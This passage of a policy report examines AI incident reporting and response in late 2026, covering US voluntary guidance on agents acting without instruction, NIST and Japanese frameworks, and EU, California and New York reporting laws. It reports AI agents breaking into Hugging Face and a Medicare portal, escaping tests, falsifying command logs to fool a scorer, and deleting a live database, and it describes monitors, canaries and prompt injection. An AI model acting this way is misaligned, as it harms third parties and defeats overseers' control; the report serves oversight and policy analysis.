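Trump's officials say that companies should lead because the United States would lose its advantage under heavy regulation. In the June executive order, published in the Federal Register, Trump attributed American leadership in AI partly to a refusal "to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the removal of Biden's AI policies among his achievements. Trump also argues that more rules would hold the country back in its competition with China, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Another argument for letting companies lead is practical, since a developer's engineers understand its models better than any official does and can change a safeguard in days, while a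 federal regulation takes years.

Clayton compares this approach with finance. He told The Wall Street Journal that regulators such as the Federal Reserve and the SEC had worked out risk models together with the industry, as El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reported. But those regulators also have legal powers that the SIF lacks: they can inspect firms or demand their records, and penalise them. Banks have good reason to be frank with regulators that can check their answers.

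The argument about China is stronger against some rules than others. A licence that held back every new model for months could well help Chinese developers. Reporting would be much less of a burden. BIS estimated that the quarterly reports it proposed in 2024 would take each of 15 companies about 330 hours a year, or roughly two months of one employee's time. The administration has also intervened in companies' business in practice. In June, it gave Anthropic about 90 minutes to comply with an export restriction, which was far more disruptive than a reporting form.

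Some of the companies want the government to do more. Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have both pushed for government guardrails. Amodei has also called for developers to pace the release of new models, and Altman and Musk have supported him. A rule that applied to every developer would protect a careful company from losing customers to a rival that skipped its tests. It would also keep a developer that searched its records and published the results, as Anthropic did in October, from being the only one to disclose embarrassing findings.

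Clear laws would also limit what officials can do to a company they dislike. In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors that its statements on AI policy could lead government bodies to target it "disproportionately or selectively". It listed possible measures including investigations, licensing restrictions and visa action against its staff, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas*. Companies list many risks in such filings, and this one is not evidence that officials planned any of these steps. But Anthropic had already faced a supply chain designation and an export restriction that year.

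Critics of industry's proposals usually object that companies ask for rules that suit them. Google and Meta can afford auditors and compliance staff that a start-up cannot, and a weak federal law could displace stronger state ones. If the reports about Zuckerberg are accurate, the accord is an example of a company writing the rules it will follow. Congress should therefore limit duties to the most capable models and have a public body decide what companies must report. The objection is a weak argument against having any law, since companies already write the rules under the present arrangement.

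Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, criticised the SIF for lacking a durable strategy backed by Congress. Her colleague Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce real protections or serve as a public relations exercise. Unlike the accord, legislation could apply to Microsoft and Amazon whether or not they signed anything, and to developers that were not invited to take part. It would be harder to undo than Biden's reporting requirement, which Trump revoked within hours of taking office. It could also let investigators demand evidence. Australian officials had to rely on what OpenAI chose to tell them about the Medicare breach, and the State Department was in much the same position with Anthropic.

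Opponents of binding oversight can point to the government's own weaknesses. CAISI has a small budget, and a new law would not by itself give it engineers who understand the models. Rules about how to test agents might be out of date before an agency finished writing them. Heavy penalties could discourage companies from looking for incidents. Anthropic found the visa forms and the murder tip in a search that no law required, and the SIF responded with a public warning.

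These objections apply more to detailed rules on how to build a model than to a narrow law on incidents. Congress could require developers to report serious events by a fixed deadline, keep the records and show them to independent investigators, and it could give some protection to companies that report promptly. The companies' engineers would still decide how to train their models and which safeguards to use. But Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI, and the SIF's conclusions on mandatory reporting will go to him and Wiles, not to Congress.

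## US federal guidance on agents that exceed their instructions

On 16 October 2026, a week after the SIF demanded immediate disclosure, three federal agencies published voluntary advice on incidents in which AI agents act without instruction. CAISSI wrote the 14-page document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, with CISA and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. ExecutiveGov reported that NIST regards it as progress on the AI Action Plan's fifteen-month-old recommendation on incident response.

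The advice is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. CISA specifically mentioned unreleased agents "with reduced safeguards", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The main OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face break-in and the one that got into the Medicare portal both fit this description.

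### What counts as a control incident

The agencies define an "SI control incident" as an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. According to the National Law Review, those measures may be meant to limit the task or keep humans in charge, and they can be "explicit or implicit". Because it includes implicit measures, the definition probably covers AISI's July tests, for which AISI had set few explicit limits.

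A "control near-miss" is an event that did not become an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The federal reporting law of 2022 does not cover such events.

In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the trouble, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as in July, when the same event was a control incident for OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face. Some control incidents involve no hacking. The agencies' examples include an agent that contacts outsiders, spends money or moves physical machinery without permission.

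The hardest word in the definition is "uninstructed". An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it. Suppose a company asks two agents to add up its unpaid invoices. The first agent cannot open one supplier's account, so it finds an employee's password in an old file and logs in. The second agent logs in with the same password because a fraudster hid a line in an invoice telling it to, a trick called prompt injection. The company's logs might look almost identical, but only the first case is a control incident, because the second agent was following the fraudster's directions. The definition excludes a model that someone has deliberately built with a hidden backdoor for the same reason.

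The distinction is useful because the two cases need different fixes. In the first, the developer has to change how the model responds to obstacles. In the second, the developer has to make the model better at ignoring commands in the documents it reads, and the police may also need to look for a fraudster.

Other cases are harder to classify. An attacker can plant false information without giving any command, and FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, warned in a public comment that agents may repeat and cite such material until it looks well supported. An agent that broke its limits because of a planted falsehood would have been misled, but it would not obviously have been "directed". Agents can also direct one another. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face joined an effort coordinated by a few other agents, but it would be odd to call them instructed for that reason. The sensible test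 is whether any person, inside or outside the company, told the group to attack.

### The ten practices

| Stage | Practice | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls | Limit what an agent can reach and make it quick to stop |
| Prepare | 2. Prepare the organisation and its staff | Settle who acts, and who accepts the risk of a test |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Notice when an agent leaves its task |
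| Detect | 4. Test and protect the monitors | Stop an agent from evading or altering them |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence | Work out what the agent did and why |
| Respond | 6. Limit and shut down unwanted activity | Stop the agent and close any way back in |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment | Avoid restarting into the same failure |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Let them protect themselves |
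| Report | 9. Notify the government | Meet legal duties and help officials see patterns |
| Report | 10. Share information publicly | Let other developers and the public learn from it |

Much of this is standard security practice. The main difference is that the agencies tell developers to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities" in the systems that contain them. An agent should have only the access its task requires. It should run on machines that engineers discard afterwards, and any internet traffic should go through a monitored gateway, and only to a short list of approved destinations. Developers should be especially careful about any way an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model unobserved, because nobody can shut down a copy they don't know about.

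The developer should assess the risks before each training run or test, though one assessment can cover several runs. Work should start or resume only if senior leadership is satisfied. If OpenAI had followed this practice, its leaders could not have resumed its cyber tests on 7 July without considering why agents had taken over the package server two days earlier.

To detect agents that exceed their instructions, developers define what each agent may do, then monitor its outputs and written reasoning, the software that connects it to tools, the machine it runs on and the network. They can also place decoys, called canaries, where no agent has reason to go. The agents should have no access to the monitors or their logs. Because the monitor may itself be a language model, developers should treat everything it reads as a possible attack on it.

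When developers investigate an incident, the agencies want people to verify key facts and any AI help to come from a different model family than the one under investigation. Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol and had no such outside help. The agencies also want developers to keep the model's weights and a record of actions that the controls blocked, which may show how long an agent had been trying to take them.

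The agencies want the agents involved to be shut down automatically and similar agents to be paused. OpenAI, by contrast, found a version of the main model still running nine days after it learned of the attack. The agencies also want shutdown policies for when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it.

Recovery is more complicated than for ordinary computer systems if the incident happened during training, because the model may learn from the developer's response. If engineers simply penalise every rule-breaking action that a monitor catches, the model may stop breaking rules, or it may learn to break them where the monitor can't detect it. The agencies therefore recommend "training-safe recovery", which neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes it harder to detect next time.

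### An invented incident

In this invented example, a developer is testing an unreleased agent by having it plan deliveries for a fictional shop on a practice copy of a booking site. The practice site fails at 2:10 am on Sunday, so the agent switches to a real freight company's site, which an engineer had left on the list of approved sites. It logs in with a customer's password from an old file and books three lorries.

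A monitor flags the login at 2:25 am. Software immediately stops the agent and pauses 40 others that use the same model. The on-call engineer can keep them stopped but has no authority to restart them. She therefore doesn't have to decide alone whether the alert justifies interrupting the work.

The team saves the model, the test environment and the logs, which show two earlier login attempts that the controls blocked. A colleague checks the main facts by hand, with help from another company's model. The agent had read no instruction to log in, and its written reasoning mentions only finishing the bookings. The team provisionally treats the event as a control incident and keeps looking for signs of an attacker.

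On Sunday morning the developer calls the freight company with the times, the account and the booking numbers, so that the company can cancel the lorries and disable the password. It also tells the customer whose password the agent used. The developer makes any legally required reports to CISA or other authorities, then voluntarily sends CAISSI and the NSA's centre an explanation of what the agent did and why. It publishes a summary once the freight company has secured the account.

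Before testing resumes, engineers rebuild the environment from clean copies, remove the freight site from the approved list and confirm that every monitor and shutdown mechanism works. They replay the record of the incident to check that the new controls would have caught it. A senior executive then signs a note describing and accepting the remaining risk. If the agent was in training, engineers also make sure that the model does not learn to treat making real bookings as a successful way to complete the task.

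If the controls had blocked all three login attempts, the event would probably have been a near-miss. It would still be worth reporting, because other developers might have left real websites on their lists.

### NIST's workshop and its plans

The agencies were building on a workshop that NIST held on 14 May 2026, with more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities and civil society. NIST has since published the findings as Internal Report 8621. According to MeriTalk, the report warns that normal response procedures "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI.

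ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes three main difficulties. Ordinary security monitoring may miss a prompt injection or a change in a model's behaviour, so participants wanted records of an agent's reasoning as well as its network traffic. Agents are also harder to contain. Disconnecting an infected computer usually isolates it, but an agent may hold permissions on a dozen outside services, and responders have to revoke each one. Finally, investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident because a model can respond differently to the same request, which makes the original records more valuable.

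Those records create a problem, because prompts and outputs can contain customers' secrets or personal data. Participants recognised this problem but did not resolve it. They also worried that an agent's failure could unfold faster than people can react, which is a strong argument for the automatic shutdowns in the October document. Companies that buy AI services need contracts that specify who must notify whom, since a single agent may involve a model developer, a cloud provider and a reseller.

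Robert Saul, who runs Amazon Web Services' incident response team for customers, argued in the workshop abstracts (NIST, 2026) that organisations were adopting AI faster than they were updating their response plans. Amazon sells AI services and help securing them. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, cautioned against reporting deadlines too short for thorough analysis. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) also warned against assuming that a duty to report can replace the ability to respond.

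The second warning is sound, because a report to the federal government would not have stopped OpenAI's agents. The first warning is convenient for companies that would have to meet the deadlines. A short initial notice, followed by the analysis, would give victims time to act without forcing engineers to guess at causes. OpenAI promised roughly this after the Medicare breach.

NIST now plans to revise its standard guide to incident response, Special Publication 800-61. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, is the current revision and dates from April 2025, according to NIST's *Incident Response* page. NIST is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and a "possible" Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The split follows the two workstreams that Raunak and Cihon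 announced at the workshop. NIST also plans to examine what companies should log, and to form a community of practitioners who would share lessons and might run exercises.

The plan has no deadlines, and its less certain half matters more for agents that act without instruction. Security teams already have a guide for dealing with intruders, but a company whose own agent misbehaves in daily use has much less guidance, because the October practices are mainly for training and testing.

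### Japan's framework

Raunak and Cihon listed a Japanese framework, AI-IRS, among the resources for the workshop. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, wrote it for a different audience: organisations that deploy and operate AI, including their executives and security teams, as well as policymakers. The institute says explicitly that the framework is not a list of best practices.

In AI-IRS, Japan AISI assumes that "incidents are inevitable" and gives organisations two criteria for judging an AI system. *Observability* is how well they can see what it is doing, and *controllability* is how well they can contain it. The institute argues that existing frameworks, including SP 800-61, do not adequately address decisions whose reasons nobody can see or abnormal behaviour that nobody can control. An organisation that cannot tell how far an incident has spread may suspend far more than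 it needs to.

A bank might use an agent to answer customers' questions and approve refunds. If the agent began approving false claims, good observability would let the bank find the affected accounts, and good controllability would let it withdraw the agent's power to issue refunds while customers still got answers. A bank with neither might have to close the whole service. Avoiding a full shutdown matters less to a developer running a test, who can usually stop everything without inconveniencing the public.

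OpenAI did poorly by these criteria in July because it was slow to notice that its agents had escaped and slow to shut them all down. The Japanese criteria help an organisation find such weaknesses and the American practices are more useful for fixing them, so companies that use agents would benefit from having both in one guide.

### Attacks that fall outside the definition

BeyondTrust, a security company, objects that the line between uninstructed and attacker-directed actions is hard to apply. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises an article that the company sponsored on the news site BleepingComputer. In the sponsored article, a BeyondTrust specialist argued that responders to an incident usually do not know why an agent acted, but do know which account it used, what that account could do and which actions it took. He thinks responders should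 first ask whose credentials the agent used.

BeyondTrust has an interest in this answer, because *The Most Powerful Actor on the Endpoint Is No Longer Human* (2026) announced the company's product for limiting what agents can do with employees' permissions. The specialist is nevertheless right about the uncertainty in the first hours. But that uncertainty need not delay anything urgent, because the developer in the invented incident would have stopped the agent, saved the evidence and called the freight company whether or not an attacker was involved.

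The exclusion does more harm to the statistics. If developers report only uninstructed actions to CAISI, officials may learn much more about agents that leave their tasks than about agents that attackers divert. CAISI's tests of DeepSeek's models showed how easily attackers can divert an agent. Part A of the revised guide could cover these attacks in similar detail, and developers could report doubtful cases without waiting to classify them.

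### Organisations on the receiving end

A broader complaint is that the agencies wrote for the companies that cause these incidents and neglected the organisations affected by them. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 cases that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. About half reached an outside party, and none of the affected organisations was training or testing an agent at the time. The author's tally exceeds 80, but the article does not list the cases.

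Mitiga sells services for detecting and investigating attacks, so it would gain if more companies saw themselves as potential victims. Its co-founder's best argument is that victims who are notified late may lose evidence, because many organisations delete their logs after 90 days. Australia heard about the Medicare breach after 84 days and Philadelphia's police heard about the false tip after 81. On a 90-day schedule, they would have had six and nine days left to save the relevant records. Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, by which time logs on that schedule would have been gone. Organisations can keep logs longer, at some cost, but faster notification by developers would help all of them at once.

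The article also notes that, under the practices, a developer should revoke only credentials "under the organization's control". A developer has no power over another company's passwords, so it could not do much more. This is one reason the call to the victim has to come early and the victim needs someone ready to answer it.

Officials have published some guidance for users of agents, so the complaint that they have neglected these users is only partly fair. The National Law Review called the October document the first government effort to advise designers and deployers on the risks of agents, but CISA (2026), the NSA and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom had already published guidance in May on adopting agents. NIST's cybersecurity centre had also issued a concept paper on agents' identities and permissions in February, according to IT Brew's *AI agents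 pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* David Soto, security chief of Trellix, another security vendor, still described federal efforts as "barely starting".

Incidents at ordinary companies show why they need more guidance. In May, an agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car businesses, ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted a live database and its backups. Its chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to delete things without asking. PocketOS was neither training a frontier model nor under attack. Limiting the agent's access would probably have saved the database, but a small software company is unlikely to look for that advice in a document about training and evaluation.

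The draft's focus may partly reflect the group that commented on it, which belongs to a NIST consortium and is meant for organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents. Security staff from hospitals or government websites might have asked for a standard warning message or a directory of emergency contacts at each developer.

### What voluntary guidance can do

No developer has to follow any of the ten practices. Developers may adopt the technical controls anyway, because escaped agents can damage a developer's own systems and drive away customers. They have less incentive to be cautious when it costs money or could embarrass them. The leaders who decide whether a training run's risk is acceptable also want to finish the run, and a frank report can still help someone sue the company.

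A National Law Review article predicts that the practices will become a benchmark for whether a company behaved reasonably. Insurers could ask about them, customers could write them into contracts, and courts could consider them after an accident. This is plausible, although the article comes from a law firm, and law firms earn fees by preparing companies for such questions. The benchmark would also take years to develop and would apply mainly to incidents that had already become public.

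The same lawyers note that the document does not discuss legal privilege, which can keep communications between a company and its lawyers out of court. They suggest running investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. This is sensible for the company, but it may make engineers less willing to share an after-action report with CAISI or a victim. The voluntary practices cannot give those reports the legal protection that a statute could.

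A Senate bill would create a narrower duty, requiring the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA.

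## Reporting laws in the European Union, California and New York

The European Union and California already require developers of the most capable AI models to report some incidents, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. These laws would probably not have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach, because they define an incident mostly by death, injury or other serious harm.

### The European Union

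Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a study of AI agents that break their limits, notes that providers of these models must report serious incidents without undue delay. They report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the models, and where appropriate to national authorities. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

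The Act counts an event as a serious incident if an AI system directly or indirectly causes one of four kinds of harm, which Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, list:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

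The definition leaves out near-misses.

Article 55 does not set a deadline in days, but a voluntary code of practice does for the companies that sign it, including OpenAI. Signatories promise a first report within two to 15 days, depending on severity, then updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The first report on a serious cybersecurity breach is due within five days. The code carries no fines of its own, but a signatory that missed its deadlines would find it harder to convince the AI Office that it had reported without undue delay.

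Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Their providers will have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report most other serious incidents. But in 2026 an EU amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The reporting duty has little practical effect until those dates.

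The Omnibus also added Article 75(1a), under which some providers will report directly to the AI Office instead of through a national authority. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) looked for reporting rules outside the United States and China and found only three that state both a deadline and a consequence for missing it, including Articles 73 and 75(1a).

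### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The state's attorney general enforces the law, and CalMatters (2025) put the maximum fine at $1 million per violation.

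Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm. The law uses this term for a risk that a single event will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.
- Developers lose control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
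- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Only the last of these can apply before anyone gets hurt.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same definition. An earlier version set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026. It still differs from California's law by giving developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). When Hochul first signed the Act in December 2025, her office said the reporting period starts once a company determines that an incident has occurred. Under that wording,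 a company could delay its report by investigating slowly.

A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) puts the maximum penalty for repeat violations at $3 million. The attorney general enforces the Act. Private parties cannot sue under it, according to the insurance and risk publisher IRMI.

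| | EU, general-purpose models (Article 55) | EU code of practice | EU, high-risk systems (Article 73) | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | In use, voluntary | Effectively postponed to 2027 and 2028 | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Who reports | Providers of models with systemic risk | Signatories | Providers of high-risk systems | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
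| What counts | Serious incident | Serious incident | Serious incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident |
| Clock starts | Not specified | Company becomes aware of its model's involvement | Provider becomes aware of the incident | Discovery | Determination that an incident occurred |
| Deadline | Without undue delay | 2 to 15 days | 2, 10 or 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is at risk |
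| Recipient | AI Office, sometimes national authorities | AI Office, sometimes national authorities | National authority, or AI Office for some providers | Office of Emergency Services (24-hour reports: police or other suitable authority) | Department of Financial Services (24-hour reports: police or other suitable authority) |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million | None of its own | Administrative fines | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations |

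Illinois has also followed California's model with SB 315, a law best known for requiring outside audits. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead author, describes the model as trusting companies to manage risk in their own way while giving public bodies the means to check their claims.

### The Medicare breach under these laws

OpenAI's agent got into Australia's Medicare statistics portal on 18 June 2026. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August and told Services Australia on 10 September.

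The breach almost certainly falls outside California's definition, and therefore New York's. It injured nobody and involved no theft of model weights. The agent got past the portal's access controls, but there is no sign that it deceived OpenAI to do so. Even if it had, accessing a server that held aggregate statistics would hardly demonstrate an increased risk of catastrophe.

The EU's definition does not fit well either. The portal kept working, it held no patient records, and there is no evidence of serious damage to property. The server was also in Australia, and OpenAI had no plans to release the model, so European law probably did not cover the event.

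If all these rules had been in force and the breach had qualified, OpenAI would have faced the following deadlines, counting from 11 August.

| Rule | Latest date for a report |
|---|---|
| California or New York, imminent risk to life (24 hours) | 12 August |
| EU code, disruption of critical infrastructure (2 days) | 13 August |
| New York, ordinary deadline (72 hours) | 14 August |
| EU code, serious cybersecurity breach (5 days) | 16 August |
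| EU code or Article 73, death (10 days) | 21 August |
| California, ordinary deadline (15 days) | 26 August |
| EU code or Article 73, longest deadline (15 days) | 26 August |
| EU, Article 55 alone | No fixed date |

OpenAI emailed Services Australia 15 days after the latest of these dates. Meeting any of them would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI found the breach.

The reports would also have gone to officials rather than to the organisation that the agent broke into. California's law lets officials pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it does not name foreign governments or the affected organisation as recipients. OpenAI could have met every deadline in the table while Services Australia's portal stayed unrepaired until September. To protect victims, a reporting law needs to include a separate duty to notify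 them.

#### A closer case

The Hugging Face break-in comes closer to California's definition. Some of OpenAI's agents tried to falsify records of their own commands to fool an automated scorer, which could amount to deceiving the developer. The test was meant to provoke hacking, not deception, so the exception for tests might not apply. The state would still have needed evidence of materially increased catastrophic risk.

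California officials said the break-in did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called the gap a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). *Deviant Machines* finds that nearly every incident it studied appears to fall outside the law, but leaves a firm conclusion to separate legal analysis.

OpenAI, which opposed a California AI safety bill in 2024, now wants the state to close the gap. In a post covered by Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it asked the state to require companies to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This requirement would probably cover the Medicare breach, in which the agent retrieved credentials and internal files.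 It would not cover Anthropic's false murder tip and visa forms, because neither involved bypassing security controls or taking confidential information.

### How officials use the reports

A developer's report to California must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved a model the company was using internally. The Office of Emergency Services must review these reports. Members of the public can also file reports, which the office may choose to review.

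Public reports could matter more than that suggests. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. If Services Australia had noticed a strange intrusion and suspected an AI model, for example, it could have told California. Carnegie's researchers list how to triage incoming reports among the decisions that California still has to make.

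From 1 January 2027, the office must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it reviewed, with names removed and figures combined. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first summary as due that day and shows none filed so far. Until then, outsiders cannot tell whether the office has received any qualifying reports. New York's financial regulator will also be able to pass reports on, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

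OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face break-in, which is the clearest known use of an official reporting channel in Europe. It is unclear whether OpenAI thought the law required this. There appears to be no public record of a fine for failing to report an AI incident under either the EU or the California law, and New York's law has not yet taken effect.

None of these governments has to send its reports to the others. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has published a common framework for AI incident reports. It could make governments' reports easier to compare, but it does not require anyone to report. The OECD's definition of an incident covers harm from the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system, so an accident during training can count, but only if it causes actual harm.

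The yearly summaries and a shared format would help officials spot patterns, but they would not help in the first hours of an emergency. The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, points out that these jurisdictions require reports, but no federal plan sets out what should happen after an AI system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

### GovAI's proposals

In *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026, Zaheed Kara of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, proposed seven changes to these laws. The paper starts from the fact that the public learned of that summer's incidents from independent researchers, company announcements, victims and government evaluators, not through the reporting laws.

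Two of the proposals would expand company reporting to include near-misses and incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Reports under SB 53 must already state whether an incident involved internal use, so California's law falls short of these proposals mostly because it requires an incident to involve injury or catastrophe.

Near-misses are useful partly because counting them shows how often a developer's controls fail. Suppose a developer reports two escapes by agents from its test environment in a year. If its controls stopped another 20 attempts, about one attempt in 11 succeeded, and the controls are poor. If they stopped 20,000, about one in 10,000 succeeded. *Deviant Machines* makes a similar case for counting the incidents that developers contain, and uses a term from criminology, the "dark figure", for events that never enter the official record. For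 example, researchers at the nonprofit Transluce found evidence that moved the earliest known agent activity from May back to March, and possibly to November 2025.

Agents run into blocked websites and missing permissions all the time, so requiring a separate report on each case would produce a large number of reports from which officials would learn little. It would make sense to require a full report when an agent gets past at least one security barrier, and quarterly totals for attempts that the first barrier stops.

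Kara also recommends piloting safe harbours, which limit a company's legal exposure if it reports early and honestly. The other four proposals concern what happens next:

- independent investigations of serious incidents and near-misses
- more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer
- rules on which records developers must keep
- plans to fix failures, with follow-up by officials and lessons shared across the industry

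Better tracing would have helped Hugging Face, which disclosed the July attack without knowing whose agents were responsible. Independent investigation would address a weakness in the EU's system, which doesn't require an outside inquiry or require developers to routinely share lessons with each other. It might also have shown why OpenAI's staff let the tests continue.

### Learning and liability

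The state laws keep reports confidential, which partly eases the conflict Hoefer describes between candid reports and legal risk. In California, members of the public cannot obtain a developer's incident report through a records request. Officials must also "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before sharing a report with another part of government.

Confidentiality does not stop California from using the reports it receives. The state's reporting section does not bar the use of reports as evidence, and the attorney general, who may share them, also brings cases. The federal cyber reporting law of 2022 will protect companies more once it takes effect. A company's opponents in court will not be able to use its report as evidence, although they will be able to prove the same facts from other records.

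#### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. SB 53 did not cover the break-in, so he relied on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unfair, unlawful and fraudulent business practices. The suit alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested a dangerous product without proper oversight and misled the public about it. Lecher (2026) reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* that Bonta is asking for civil penalties and changes to the company's practices. The court has not yet ruled on the case.

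Company lawyers could draw opposite lessons from the case. OpenAI had published a detailed technical report on an event it had no duty to report to California, and the state sued over that event. But Bonta also complained that OpenAI had given too little detail about dozens of other incidents, so saying less is also risky.

A safe harbour for incident reports could resolve much of this while leaving companies liable for their conduct. Bonta could still use logs and witnesses to argue that OpenAI ran its tests recklessly, but he could not quote the company's incident report against it. A company that hid an incident or falsified its report should lose the protection.

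#### What aviation offers

European aviation is often cited as a system that gets people to admit mistakes. EU aviation rules combine mandatory and voluntary reporting with a "just culture", which avoids punishing people for honest errors, and require officials to remove identifying details. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reports for AI agents, describes these rules and suggests a similar approach for Article 73 of the AI Act.

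Two differences weaken the comparison between aviation and AI. Aviation's protections mainly cover individuals, such as a pilot who misread an instrument, whereas an AI developer is a company that chose to run a risky test. There are also far fewer frontier developers than airlines, so if California published an account of agents attacking a website that hosts AI models without naming the company, readers would still know which one was involved.

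*Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends that standard reports use broad categories instead of written accounts, with enough reports in each category to hide who sent them. With so few developers, the categories would have to be so broad that engineers would learn little from them. The paper also suggests giving different readers different amounts of detail. This is the better solution here, since the public could get totals while investigators get the full record.

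Leading developers can warn each other about threats and flaws through the Frontier Model Forum, which cautions against rules that would accidentally make such warnings trigger a reporting duty. This is a fair concern when a developer shares news of a new jailbreak, but telling competitors about a break-in should not exempt a company from reporting it to the government.

#### Employees who speak up

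SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that because the law's duties are binding, it also protects an employee who exposes a failure to meet them.

The narrow definition of an incident also weakens this protection. If an OpenAI safety engineer had told the state on 5 July that agents had taken over the company's package server, she could not easily have claimed to be exposing a violation, because OpenAI had no clear duty to report the takeover. She would instead have needed reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. That standard would be hard to meet for someone who had just found agents leaving each other messages. She would have had a much stronger claim to protection if the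 law covered near-misses.

### Attempts to override the state laws

As of December 2026, no US federal law sets a general requirement for AI developers to report incidents, and none overrides the state laws that require reporting. The main dispute in Congress is whether a federal law should replace state rules (pre-emption) or set a minimum that states can exceed.

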